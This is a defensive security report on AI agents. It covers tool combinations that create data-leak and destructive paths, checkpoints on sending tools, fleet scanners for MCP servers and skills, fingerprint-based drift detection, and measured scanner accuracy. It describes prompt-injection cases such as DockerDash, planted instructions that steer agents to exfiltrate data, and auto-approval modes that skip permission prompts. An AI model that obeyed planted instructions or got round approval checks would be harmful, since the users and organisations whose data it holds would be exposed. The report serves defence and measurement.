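Suppose a support agent has nine tools. Three read content that outsiders can write: web pages, incoming tickets and public issues. Four read private data: customer records, contracts, internal documents and a staff calendar. Two send information out, one by email and one by posting on a public forum. A leak path uses one tool from each group, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible paths.

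| Change | Leak paths | Paths with no person on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 24 | 24 |
| Remove one private data tool | 18 | 18 |
| Remove one untrusted content tool | 16 | 16 |
| Remove one sender | 12 | 12 |
| Put a checkpoint on one sender | 24 | 12 |
| Put a checkpoint on both senders | 24 | 0 |

Removing a tool from the smallest group eliminates the most paths, but an agent with 12 paths isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one with 24, because an attacker needs only one. If the attacker would have used email anyway, removing the forum tool makes no difference. The count is more useful for deciding where to put a control. Checkpoints on the two sending tools cover every path, whereas covering every path at the private data tools would take four checkpoints and interrupt much more ordinary work.

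This works only if the scanner has found every sender. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry information out. If the tool that reads web pages accepts any address the agent writes, it is a third sender, and the agent then has 36 paths, 12 of which avoid both checkpoints. The travel assistant in Meta's example avoids this problem because it can open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself.

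OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that requiring approval to send a message doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read, or stop it from disclosing them by another permitted route. It recommends limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send. If the support agent never needs the contracts, removing the tool that reads them is worthwhile even when both sending tools require human approval, because it limits the harm if a person approves the wrong email.

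If someone later adds a tool that permanently deletes customer records, the agent gains three destructive flows, one for each source of untrusted content. The checkpoints on the senders don't affect these flows, so the delete tool needs its own checkpoint.

Invariant Labs (2025) argues that because an agent can use any combination of its tools, a proper analysis has to consider every possible set. Nine tools form 512 sets, and 30 tools form more than a billion. A scanner doesn't have to list them all, because a set allows a leak only if its tools fill all three roles. The scanner can label each tool once and then check whether the agent's tools fill every role.

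### How common the combinations are

The most widely reported figures come from Noma's 2026 analysis, *Lethal by Design*, which sorted popular tool servers and Skills (written instructions that an agent loads) into eight categories of risky capability. According to Help Net Security, about one in four servers allows arbitrary code execution. Half of the servers that can communicate externally also take untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Security Boulevard reports that 76% of the servers in organisations have high-risk capabilities and 60% can change state or data.

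Noma sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if these numbers are alarming. Both articles give the sample only as "hundreds" of servers and Skills, so readers can't work out how precise the percentages are. The code-execution figure is still plausible because it falls within the 18% to 36% range that Guo and colleagues' source-code search implies.

Noma's claim that half of communicating servers have the full combination is harder to reconcile with other work. In the sample Zhao and colleagues collected, only two of the 96 servers with a confirmed sending tool (about 2%) had all three components. munio's maker ran the open-source scanner on 763 public servers and reports toxic data flows in about 350 of them (46%), which is close to Noma's result.

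Much of the gap probably comes from whether the count includes every tool that appears able to serve as a component or only those that do so in a test. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the language model marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but the researchers confirmed only 1,062 by running them. The stricter count may be too low, because some tools depend on outside systems that the researchers couldn't control. Noma also looked at popular servers, which may have more functions than the average public one.

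None of these figures measures the share of agents with a leak path, which matters more to a security team than the share of servers. The closest is Noma's estimate that a typical enterprise has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. With that many, the enterprise would have to separate tools carefully to keep any one agent from having all three components.

### An order of danger

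A team with hundreds of agents has to decide which configurations to deal with first. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. The order below is based on that effect and on how much has to go wrong before harm occurs.

| Place | Configuration | What has to happen before harm occurs |
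| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Shell that anyone on the network can use without authentication | Someone finds the address and misuses the shell |
| 2 | Shell with auto-approval, untrusted input and credentials on the machine | The model follows planted instructions or makes a serious mistake |
| 3 | Leak path with no checkpoint | The model follows planted instructions to read private data and send it out |
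| 4 | Destructive tool with no checkpoint | The model follows planted instructions or makes a mistake |
| 5 | Shell in a sandbox or behind a checkpoint | The model fails, and so does the sandbox or the reviewer |

An open network shell ranks first because an attacker can use it without deceiving an agent. The attacker goes straight to the server, bypassing both the model's resistance to planted instructions and the host application's command approvals. Padilla assumes an attacker who has no prior knowledge of the server and can only send it web requests. Those requests are enough to find and use the shell, because a server with no authentication gives any caller a list of its tools and how to use them.

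The auto-approved shell would be more urgent to fix than the open one if it ran on an administrator's laptop with keys to the company's cloud account and the open shell ran in an empty container that could reach nothing else. Putting the open shell on an internal network also reduces the danger, but by less, because an attacker who controls any machine on that network can still use it.

The auto-approved shell ranks above a leak path because it can both leak data and take destructive actions without any other tool. Credentials on the machine extend the damage to other systems. Help Net Security describes a case called DockerDash, in which Docker's assistant inspected a software package containing planted instructions and then ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls, so careful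 rules on an agent's other tools may not help.

Removing any part of this configuration makes it less dangerous. Without untrusted input, the main concern is the agent's own mistakes, and without credentials, the damage is mostly limited to one machine. A leak path should come first if it exposes patient records and the shell is on a build machine that can contact only a package registry and holds only a test database password.

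The closest call is whether to rank a leak path or a destructive tool first. A destructive flow needs two components instead of three, and an agent can delete something without any attacker, which are good reasons to rank the destructive tool first. The main reason to rank the leak path first is that an organisation can often restore deleted records from a backup but can't take back data that a stranger has copied. People also tend to notice missing records, while a leak may go undetected for months.

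The destructive tool should come first if nobody has tested the backups, if the tool can send money, or if the private data is trivial. Better models could also reverse the order across whole fleets, because such leaks usually depend on planted instructions. If models learn to ignore nearly all of those instructions, accidental deletion will become the larger problem. Trajectory Labs' failed injection attempts suggest that this may already be happening with some models, but an attacker who can keep trying new wording may do better than a fixed set of tests.

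A shell in a sandbox or behind a checkpoint ranks last because the agent can do harm outside those limits only if the sandbox or checkpoint also fails. The sandbox is usually stronger because it works no matter how persuasive the agent's request is, whereas people approve many requests they should refuse. A contained shell should still rank above a destructive tool if the sandbox holds a token for publishing code to the company's main repository and the tool can delete only documents with a full version history.

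### Reasoned, not measured

The order above is based on reasoning rather than measurement, because no published study appears to give incident rates by configuration. Such a study would need to count how many agents ran with each combination of settings and how many of them caused harm over the same period. Zhao and colleagues, Noma and Padilla instead counted what agents or callers could do. Cases such as ForcedLeak and DockerDash show that a combination can be dangerous in practice, but nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble.

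The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions in auto mode and with manual approval, but it covers only one setting. The second place in the table is for a shell that runs commands without any review. If a classifier reviews the commands, the combination might belong lower, but the classifier's published miss rates vary too much to say how much lower.

Noma suggests a different way of ranking agents, based on their capabilities, autonomy and permissions. It says these factors multiply, so an agent with broad capabilities remains manageable if it has almost no autonomy. This is a sensible approach, but no published data supports the multiplication. It also relies on a person catching the bad action, which often doesn't happen.

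### If nearly every useful agent has a leak path

Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the method an emerging technique and rates it "Assess", which is short of recommending adoption. One objection is that the method flags nearly every useful agent. A mail assistant reads private, untrusted messages and sends replies, so it has a leak path by design. If a scanner reports all such agents alike, the security team learns little about which to deal with first.

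This is a good argument against raising an alarm for every path. A more useful scan would check whether each path has human supervision or an enforced limit. The Rule of Two likewise allows an agent to have all three properties under supervision. If the mail assistant shows every draft to its user before sending, the scanner can record the path as supervised and prioritize agents that send without review.

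The scanner can also combine results that have the same remedy. It should report the support agent's 24 paths as one problem with two senders, because checkpoints on those senders would cover all the paths. Listing 24 separate problems would make the support agent look worse than an agent with a single path to the company's payroll.

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* proposes scoring the remaining unsupervised paths by how sensitive the data is, how easily an attacker could exploit the path, how much the agent can access and where the data could go. A path that could send production passwords to any web address would score far above one that could send harmless metadata to a controlled internal system. Snyk sells this kind of analysis and offers no evidence that the scores predict harm, but a careful reviewer would ask about the same four factors.

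Snyk also recommends blocking only the dangerous combination. For example, the support agent could read public issues and send customer data to an approved partner, but it could not send customer data to an arbitrary address after reading a public issue. This preserves most of the agent's usefulness, but something outside the model must track what the agent has read and block the call that would complete the combination.

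Some agents need all the components and have nobody to supervise them. Meta acknowledges that its rule is hard to apply to background processes, where human approval can be disruptive or ineffective. Products that filter out planted instructions may help, but Willison considers even a claimed 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. A scanner's warning about one of these agents is therefore valid, because the organisation is relying on the model to ignore planted instructions every time. Whoever is responsible for the data should decide whether that is acceptable.

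## How a scanner inspects a fleet of agents

A security team can't look for dangerous combinations until it knows which agents it has, what their tools do and which calls need approval. A scanner gathers this information in six steps. It finds the host applications and their settings files, lists the tool servers, gets each server's tools, classifies what the tools can do, adds the permission settings, and compares the result with the last approved state. Later steps can't inspect a server that an early step missed.

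Three current tools do different parts of this work. Snyk Agent Scan, formerly called mcp-scan, finds the agents on a machine and connects to their servers. Cisco's MCP Scanner checks servers with text patterns and, optionally, a language model. mcpscan, by the developer glatinone, only reads files. It installs as mcpscan-cli and is a different program from mcp-scan.

### Finding the settings files

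All three tools look for settings files in known places. mcpscan checks one user-level file for each of seven host applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Cline. Snyk lists 13 applications, among them Codex and Gemini CLI. Cisco's tool also scans "well-known" locations, but the overview of its documentation doesn't name them. A scanner misses any application that isn't on its list, and the study of 1,723 host applications found no common file name to search for instead.

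Some settings are stored outside text files. MCPProxy, a program that connects agents to tool servers, keeps its approval records in a database file, according to MCPProxy's *Security Scanner Plugin System*. A scanner that reads only JSON files can't tell which servers someone has approved in MCPProxy.

A hosted agent may leave nothing on the user's laptop for a scanner to find. Claude's connectors, for example, link a Claude account to services such as Slack and Google Drive. *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration*, by the security vendor Bold Security, reports that a personal account can end up connected to company data and that security teams rarely see this. To find these connections, an organisation needs records from the agent's vendor or the connected service.

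Other security software doesn't fill these gaps. An MCP server started through npx appears in no dependency file, and inventory software doesn't register it as an application, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026).

The developer may not know about the server either. The same article describes Glow Labs research on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested outdated servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its training data. Because the research covered only such sessions, the figure doesn't measure how common this is overall, but it suggests that asking developers what they have installed won't produce a complete list.

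### What a server entry shows

Each entry in a server list has a name and either a launch command or a web address. Some also have environment variables or login details. mcpscan can detect a good deal from the entry alone. For example, it reports a network server whose entry has no login header or contains a token in plain text.

However, the entry shows how the client connects, which may not match how the server behaves. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, used the scanner mcp-audit to check the entries for 10 network servers. The scanner reported that seven had no authentication, but three of those required a login.

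A repository can also start its own servers through a .mcp.json file as soon as a coding agent trusts the folder. mcp-audit flagged such a file in both of the repositories Cankurt tested, and Cankurt reports that neither Cisco's tool nor mcp-scan checked for this. mcpscan reads these files only when someone points it at the project folder, so a team has to know where its developers keep their projects.

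### Starting a server in order to inspect it

A scanner sends a server a tools/list request to learn which tools it offers. A local server can't answer until it is running, so the scanner first has to run the launch command. If that command is malicious, the scan itself does the damage. This can happen even if no working tool server starts, as in the case that ITPro reported.

Snyk warns about this prominently. According to its documentation for version 0.5.0, the scanner shows the user each local server's command and asks for consent before running it. If the user declines, the scanner records the refusal and doesn't start the server. Snyk also recommends scanning untrusted configurations inside a sandbox. Cisco's documentation overview describes launching local servers but doesn't mention a consent step.

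Asking for consent before starting each server works when a developer scans one laptop, but not when an automated scan covers a thousand, because nobody is there to answer. For automated runs, Snyk provides a setting that starts every server without asking, and advises using it only where someone has verified all the commands. But a team that has verified every command on every machine has already done much of the scan by hand. Snyk's scanner also has a background mode that scans machines at regular intervals and reports to a central console, but the public instructions don't explain how consent works in that mode.

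Running the server in a disposable container removes most of the danger but can change the result. Without the developer's credentials, the server might list fewer tools or fail to start. Snyk's scanner stops waiting for a server after 10 seconds by default. The report has to mark servers that fail to start or time out as unscanned, because otherwise a reader could mistake an empty result for a clean one.

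mcpscan avoids the problem by never starting a server or using the network. This makes it safe to run anywhere, but it can't ask a network server for its tools. It also skips node_modules, the folders where npm puts installed packages. Its discovery mode checks only the settings files, so it won't find a shell in the code of a server that those files start.

For servers from a public package registry, MCPProxy downloads the package and unpacks it without running it. It tells npm to ignore the package's install scripts. For Python, it accepts only prebuilt packages, because even reading an unbuilt package's metadata can run code. It refuses entries that point to a web address or a local folder. Other scanners can then read the package's source code, though if the entry doesn't specify a version, that code may differ from what is on the developer's machine.

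Cisco's tool can also analyse a saved tool list. MCPProxy runs it this way and adds a caveat to every result, because a "safe" result applies to the saved definitions, not to the live server.

A team with many machines could read the files on all of them first, then start each distinct server once in a container. Developers in one organisation probably use many of the same servers, so one run could provide the tool list for hundreds of laptops, but only if the launch command and package version are the same on each.

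Connecting can also expose confidential information. Snyk's scanner sends tool names, descriptions and Skills to Snyk for analysis, and an internal tool's description may name systems that the organisation would rather keep private. Snyk says it doesn't store the contents or results of tool calls. Cisco's text patterns and all of mcpscan's checks work without an account at an outside service.

### Classifying what the tools can do

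After collecting the tools, the scanner has to decide which can run shell commands, which read private data and which can do lasting damage. Cisco's scanner can examine a tool's description with a language model, Cisco's own analysis service or text patterns called YARA rules. If the server's source code is available, Cisco also offers a deeper scan of what the code does. Cankurt ran only the YARA rules on 433 tools and got four reports of code execution, including one for a tool that creates and runs functions inside a PostgreSQL database.

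Snyk's tool reports shell access less directly. Invariant Labs' published list of issue codes for the scanner has no code for a tool that runs commands, though such a tool can appear in a toxic flow. A code for Skills covers instructions that compromise the user's machine. In skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026), the scanner applied that code to a Skill that allows any local shell command. The finding was titled "Attempt to modify system services" and rated medium severity, so a team searching the titles for "shell" would miss it.

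A threshold can hide a capability too. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for its fleet product, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 for each category of risk. By default, the product raises an issue only at 600 or above, and somebody has to look in the server's risk profile to find lower scores. Exceptions can also hide problems. A tool on Snyk's whitelist shows as green even if the scanner detects an issue, and an ignore file in a scanned folder silently suppresses mcpscan's findings. A fleet report should therefore list every exception.

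A tool's description can accurately state its purpose but omit what an agent can do with it. Help Net Security reports that an unpatched flaw, found by Glow Labs in an archived browser server, lets an agent start any program on the machine. A scanner that relies on the server's description would label it a browser tool and miss this capability.

Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* explains that hooks are commands that a user defines and Claude Code runs at set points. Hooks are in a settings file, so a scanner that only queries servers for their tools won't find them. mcpscan checks hooks for dangerous commands, but the documentation for the other two scanners doesn't mention hooks.

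Written instructions can also lead an agent to use a shell it already has. Snyk's tool scans Skills, and Cisco's tool scans the general instructions that a server sends when a client connects. The documentation for the three tools describes no specific check for CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads in each project.

### Adding approvals and checkpoints

Of the three, only mcpscan has a documented check for auto-approval. It flags wildcard rules such as Bash(\*), the bypassPermissions mode and auto-approve settings by matching text in files. Its documentation describes no step that combines the files to determine which permissions are in effect, so it would probably report bypassPermissions in a project file even though Claude Code ignores the setting there.

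mcpscan's discovery mode could also miss the setting in the file where it takes effect. For Claude Code, it checks .claude.json in the home directory, but a developer sets the starting mode for all projects in .claude/settings.json. A team has to point mcpscan at the second file separately.

Settings files don't show the options a developer uses at launch, such as the Claude Code flag that, according to Anthropic, disables all permission prompts. A scanner could look for the flag in launch scripts and in the command lines of running programs, but none of the three is documented as doing this. If an administrator has disabled bypassPermissions in managed settings, the scanner only needs to confirm that setting.

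None of the tools documents a general check for human checkpoints. The closest is an mcpscan rule for automated GitHub workflows. It reports any workflow that untrusted content can trigger and that uses a stored secret, unless the workflow file names a protected environment or checks who triggered the workflow. GitHub can require a reviewer's approval before a job uses a protected environment, but reviewers are listed in GitHub's settings, so the file doesn't prove that anyone has to approve the job.

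| | Snyk Agent Scan | Cisco MCP Scanner | mcpscan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it obtains tools | Connects to servers, with consent for local ones | Connects to servers, or reads a saved list or source code | Reads files only |
| Shell access | Indirectly, through toxic flows and a code for Skills | Yes, from descriptions or source code | Yes, from source code |
| Auto-approval | Not documented | Not documented | Wildcards, bypassPermissions and auto-approve settings |
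| Human checkpoints | Not documented | Not documented | Some GitHub workflows only |
| Changes since an earlier scan | Tool descriptions | Not documented | Web domains of network servers |
| Central reporting for a fleet | Yes | Not documented | No |

A team that ran all three tools would probably still have to compute effective permissions and trace checkpoints itself, though any of the tools may do more than its public documentation describes.

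### Detecting drift with fingerprints

Even a complete scan goes out of date, and public tool servers can appear and disappear within days. Drift is a change in a tool, server or setting after someone reviewed or approved it. To detect drift, a scanner needs a record of the approved state, called a baseline.

Scanners often store this record as fingerprints, which are short values that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one. When somebody approves the get_weather tool, the scanner computes a fingerprint from its description and input schema, then repeats the calculation at the next scan. If get_weather has gained an argument called "command", the fingerprints differ even though the tool's name is the same.

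mcpscan includes an optional component that does this while an application is running, but a developer has to build it into the application. The fingerprint shows that something changed but not what, so it's worth keeping the approved text as well.

A fingerprint of a tool's definition can't detect changes to the code behind it or to the server's configuration entry. According to Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the Herkos scanner compares only tool descriptions with its baseline, so it can't detect a new launch command. A useful baseline therefore also covers the launch command and its arguments, the web address, the package version and the permission settings. MCPProxy's approval record includes the fingerprint of the server's container image and the approver's name.

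A host application's own approval may not protect against drift. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Kev Breen, August 2026) reports that once a user trusts a folder in Claude Code, that trust also covers later changes to the folder's tool-server settings. Anthropic considers this the intended behaviour.

If a network server moves to a new domain, mcpscan reports the change once and then accepts the new domain as its baseline. A team that misses that report won't see the change in the next one. Reporting the change until a person approves it would be safer, though noisier. Someone also needs to review the baseline at the start, because mcpscan records whatever domain it finds on its first run.

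### The 2026 census of silent drift

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest measurement of drift. It covers the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026, which had 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next, which gave 37,160 comparisons. Each comparison covered the server's description, packages and network addresses as recorded in the registry.

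| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
| --- | --- |
| Any change in the three fields | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Network address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts toward the 40.6%, including one that only corrects a spelling mistake. Most of the servers with silent drift had a rewritten description, so the figure is a poor measure of how many became more dangerous.

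The 370 servers behind the 4.2% kept their registry names while their traffic went to a different host, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed them. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. One server had published 1,159 versions, so Kraishan checked whether a few busy publishers had distorted the result. Limiting each server to 20 comparisons changed the 4.2% by less than 0.05 percentage points.

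The census can't measure how often tools change, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A server could add a shell tool without changing any of the three fields, so the real rate of drift among these servers could be higher than 51.1%. The rate across the whole registry could be lower, because 12,743 servers have published only one version and can't be checked for drift.

Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they started. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed. That seems too strong. The count appears to start at first publication, so many of the early changes may be publishers correcting a new listing, and someone who installs the server months later would review the corrected version. The median gap of one day between changed versions is better evidence that a quarterly comparison is too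 slow, although busy publishers may contribute many of those short gaps.

Kraishan also searched the servers' source code for security weaknesses. Among 6,699 servers with both several versions and available code, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance could explain both. But the comparison doesn't adjust for code size, and larger servers had more findings in Kraishan's other analysis. The search also produced many false alarms. It is therefore reasonable to inspect servers with drift sooner, but drift isn't evidence that a server is unsafe.

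### Which changes need a new review

Users will soon ignore a scanner that treats every change alike. In Cankurt's test of 33 local servers, mcp-scan reported 33 changed definitions, most of them harmless. Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a new host as a breaking change that requires fresh consent. Meanwhile, Kraishan recommends that host applications remember the approved host and package fingerprint and alert the user if either changes.

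A scanner can apply the same idea by classifying the tool again after a change. If the description has changed but the tool's capabilities appear the same, the scanner can log the change for later review. A new host, launch command or shell-capable tool should return the server to unapproved status until someone reviews it. A wider approval rule should do the same, even if the server hasn't changed, because an agent may now be able to use the server's tools without asking.

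## How accurate the scanners are

Reclassifying a tool after every change helps only if the scanner classifies it correctly. Scan results often merge two judgements: whether a tool is hostile, meaning somebody built or altered it to do harm, and whether it gives an agent dangerous power, whatever its maker intended. A scanner can be good at one judgement and useless at the other, and most published accuracy tests cover only hostility.

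These tests report recall, the share of bad items that the scanner flags, and the false positive rate, the share of good items that it flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both rates and on how common bad items are.

### A tool-list scanner against tampered servers

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested version 4.8.1 of Cisco's MCP Scanner in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They wrote patches for 31 real third-party servers to imitate a compromised package, for example by making a tool quietly read a credentials file. A Claude model then carried out tasks with these servers, in a fresh container for each session. The scanner checked the tool lists from 1,907 sessions offline, using its text patterns and no language model.

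King and colleagues scored 1,871 of those sessions and counted 731 as malicious because the attack had visibly taken effect. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged about 186 of the other 1,140, a false positive rate of 16.3%. Of the flagged sessions, 38% were malicious, compared with 39% of all scored sessions.

Much of this failure comes from what the scanner reads. Of the 82 harmful patches, 52 changed the server's behaviour but not its tool list, so a scanner that reads only the list has to give the tampered server the same result as the original. Other patches altered a description, but without using the phrases the scanner's rules look for.

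The false positive rate is probably overstated. In some of the 1,140 sessions, a tampered server was running but the agent never used the altered tool. A defender would want that server flagged, but the test counts the flag as false, and it is unclear how many of the 186 false positives were like this. The test also counts sessions rather than servers, so one harmless server whose description happens to trigger a flag could produce many false positives. Recall depends on the mix of patches, and Cisco's optional language model and source-code scan might have caught some patches that the text patterns missed.

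### Why equal rates are no better than chance

A scanner that flagged 16% of servers at random would flag about 16% of the hostile servers and about 16% of the harmless ones. When recall equals the false positive rate, a flag gives no information about whether a server is hostile.

King and colleagues applied default rules from Falco, a widely used program that watches running Linux systems for suspicious behaviour, to Claude Code sessions. The rules caught every malicious session, but they also flagged every other session, because Claude Code starts shells and writes hidden temporary files during normal work. Recall and the false positive rate were both 100%, so the rules were useless for telling malicious sessions from harmless ones.

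In a real fleet, far fewer than 39% of servers are likely to be hostile. If an organisation had 1,000 servers and 20 were hostile, then at the rates in Cisco's test the scanner would correctly flag about 3 of the 20 (15.9%) and wrongly flag about 160 of the other 980 (16.3%). Investigating all 163 flagged servers would uncover 3 hostile ones, or just under 2%, about as many as checking 163 servers at random. About 2% of the 837 unflagged servers (17) would also be hostile, so a clean result wouldn't be reassuring either.

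A much better detector still produces more false flags than correct ones when hostile servers are this rare. King and colleagues trained several detectors on records of what each session did, including the requests that programs made to the operating system. One had a recall of 92.2% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. With the same 1,000 servers, those rates would give 18 correct flags and 37 false ones. The detector had also trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on. It can't replace a check before installation because it can only flag a session after the attack has happened.

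### Tests on agent skills

Several other tests cover skills instead of tool servers. A skill is a package of written instructions for a particular job, usually in a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts or reference documents alongside it. The agent loads the instructions into the model's context when the skill seems relevant to a task. A skill can include an instruction to run a command, but the agent can follow it only if the host application gives it a way to run that command.

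Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They removed duplicates and any skill labelled both malicious and benign. They ran three scanners on the main instruction text, without any bundled scripts. The last two columns below apply the scanners' rates to an imaginary set of 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious.

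| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 6.4% | 0.8% | 1 | 8 |
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 11 | 442 |
| SkillSpector, language model off | 3.3% | 0.2% | 1 | 2 |

Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector missed nearly all the malicious skills. SkillFortify wrongly flagged between 42% and 50% of the benign skills in each of four test sets drawn from the benchmark.

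About 81% of SkillFortify's flags in the benchmark were right, mainly because 77% of the skills were malicious. In the imaginary set, only 11 of SkillFortify's 453 flags would be right, or about 2.4%. A benchmark's precision figure is therefore of little use to a security team unless malicious items are about as common in the team's own fleet.

A flag from one of the scanners that flag fewer skills is worth following up. Cisco's scanner was eight times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a benign one. But the absence of a flag from it is very weak evidence that a skill is safe, because it would miss about 19 of the 20 malicious skills.

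Wang and colleagues also trained text classifiers. The best one caught 96% of malicious skills in a random sample of the benchmark and wrongly flagged 9% of benign ones. On three collections that it hadn't trained on, it still caught 96% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62% of benign ones, apparently because their writing style was unfamiliar. A vendor that tests its scanner on data resembling the training data could easily publish an accuracy figure that customers won't see in practice.

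Some of these findings also apply to tool servers. A tool description is ordinary language that the model reads, so a text-pattern scanner has the same trouble with unexpected wording, and it again raises many false flags because hostile items are rare. The percentages don't apply, because most skills contain only text, whereas a server's behaviour depends on code that may be on another company's machine. Tests on skill text don't cover changes like the 52 patches that left the tool list unchanged. A scanner might do better than these figures if it can read a server's source code, and worse if it can't.

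### Scanners that disagree about the same skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The first, VirusTotal, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. The second, a static analyser, searches for risky patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, used a language model in this study to judge what each skill's instructions would let an agent do.

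Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 468. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two scanners agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value for any pair was 0.082. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reported similarly low agreement between a language-model scanner, a static analyser and VirusTotal on a later snapshot of ClawHub. Of the 24,148 listings that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged 446.

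The kappa of 0.082 between SkillSpector and the static analyser makes their disagreement look worse than it is. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser flagged 4,434, including 79% that SkillSpector also flagged. Because of that difference in totals, their kappa would have been only about 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analyser did. VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer pair to compare, since they flagged similar numbers of skills. They do disagree, with only 586 flags in common and a kappa of 0.054.

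Low agreement among the scanners doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether any of them is. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look for different things, and support this by comparing their flags with ClawHub's own automated verdicts.

| ClawHub's verdict | Number of skills | VirusTotal flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% |
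| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector's flags mostly concern how much authority a skill has and how openly the skill discloses it. As a test for malice, they would be worse than chance here, because SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of malicious skills and 49% of all the others. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the user's own login, got a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. The high score reflects how much access the skill has, and ClawHub still judged the skill clean because it does what it claims to do.

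The verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a language model produced them partly from the scanners' own results. Some skills were also labeled "malicious" because ClawHub refuses to distribute tools for abuse, such as a browser skill that promotes evading bot detection. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which has an interest in explaining why SkillSpector did not flag malicious skills. Their explanation is still plausible, since antivirus engines look for known malware in files and SkillSpector looks mainly at instructions and declared capabilities.

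SkillSpector's results also changed greatly with its configuration. It flagged 3.3% of the malicious skills in the benchmark and almost no benign ones when its language model was off and only its strictest result counted. It flagged nearly half of the skills on ClawHub when the language model was on and milder warnings were included. The two sets of skills differ, but probably not enough to explain that gap. A team that changes a scanner's settings therefore can't rely on accuracy figures measured with different ones.

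Xiong and Zhang compared scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on each one. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal caught 25% and the static analyser 22%. The reviewers also thought that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed attention.

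The sample came from 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archived copy, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved human review, whether or not it involved malice, but under their rules a sensitive capability alone was not enough. The audit therefore doesn't measure how well the scanners detect either malice or sensitive capabilities.

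### Tests of capability detection

Direct tests of capability detection are harder to find. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's auditing framework, which automatically identifies high-risk capabilities in tool servers and recommends limits, such as running the server in a container with the least privilege it needs. This is close to what a fleet scan should do, but the paper's short description gives no recall or false positive rate.

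Xiong and Zhang wrote their own capability detector, with rules for twelve kinds of privilege. It found evidence of shell execution in 58% of the 64,324 skills it could read. Nearly all the matches came from patterns in the text, such as a block of shell commands, rather than from capabilities the skill formally declared. Xiong and Zhang note that the detector's precision and recall still need validation. Some of those command blocks could be installation instructions for a human reader, in which case 58% is too high.

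MCPInspect, Stein's language model and Yan's program for categorising tools each did fairly well in the small checks described earlier. This suggests that software can often work out what a tool does from its code or description, but none of those checks covered a working fleet.

None of these studies tests whether a scanner correctly identifies auto-approved tool calls or missing human checkpoints in a fleet of agents. Majeed and colleagues came closest when they checked their own classifier, but the classifier looked for an approval step in an application's code, not for whether anyone had switched it on.

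A team could run its own test of how well a scanner detects auto-approval, because the host application's documented rules usually determine the right answer. The team could set up test accounts with known modes and rules, including some where one settings file overrides another, and count how many results the scanner gets right. Human checkpoints are harder to test because the step that holds an action for approval may be in a code repository or payment system that the scanner never examines.

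### Whether capability is easier to detect than intent

Capability is probably easier to detect than malicious intent. An agent can use a tool only if the model is given a description of what it does, so an honest developer has to describe a shell tool as something that runs commands. The tool list may contain no evidence of a hostile developer's purpose. A tester can also confirm a capability by running a harmless command on a copy of the server, but no similar test can prove that a developer means well.

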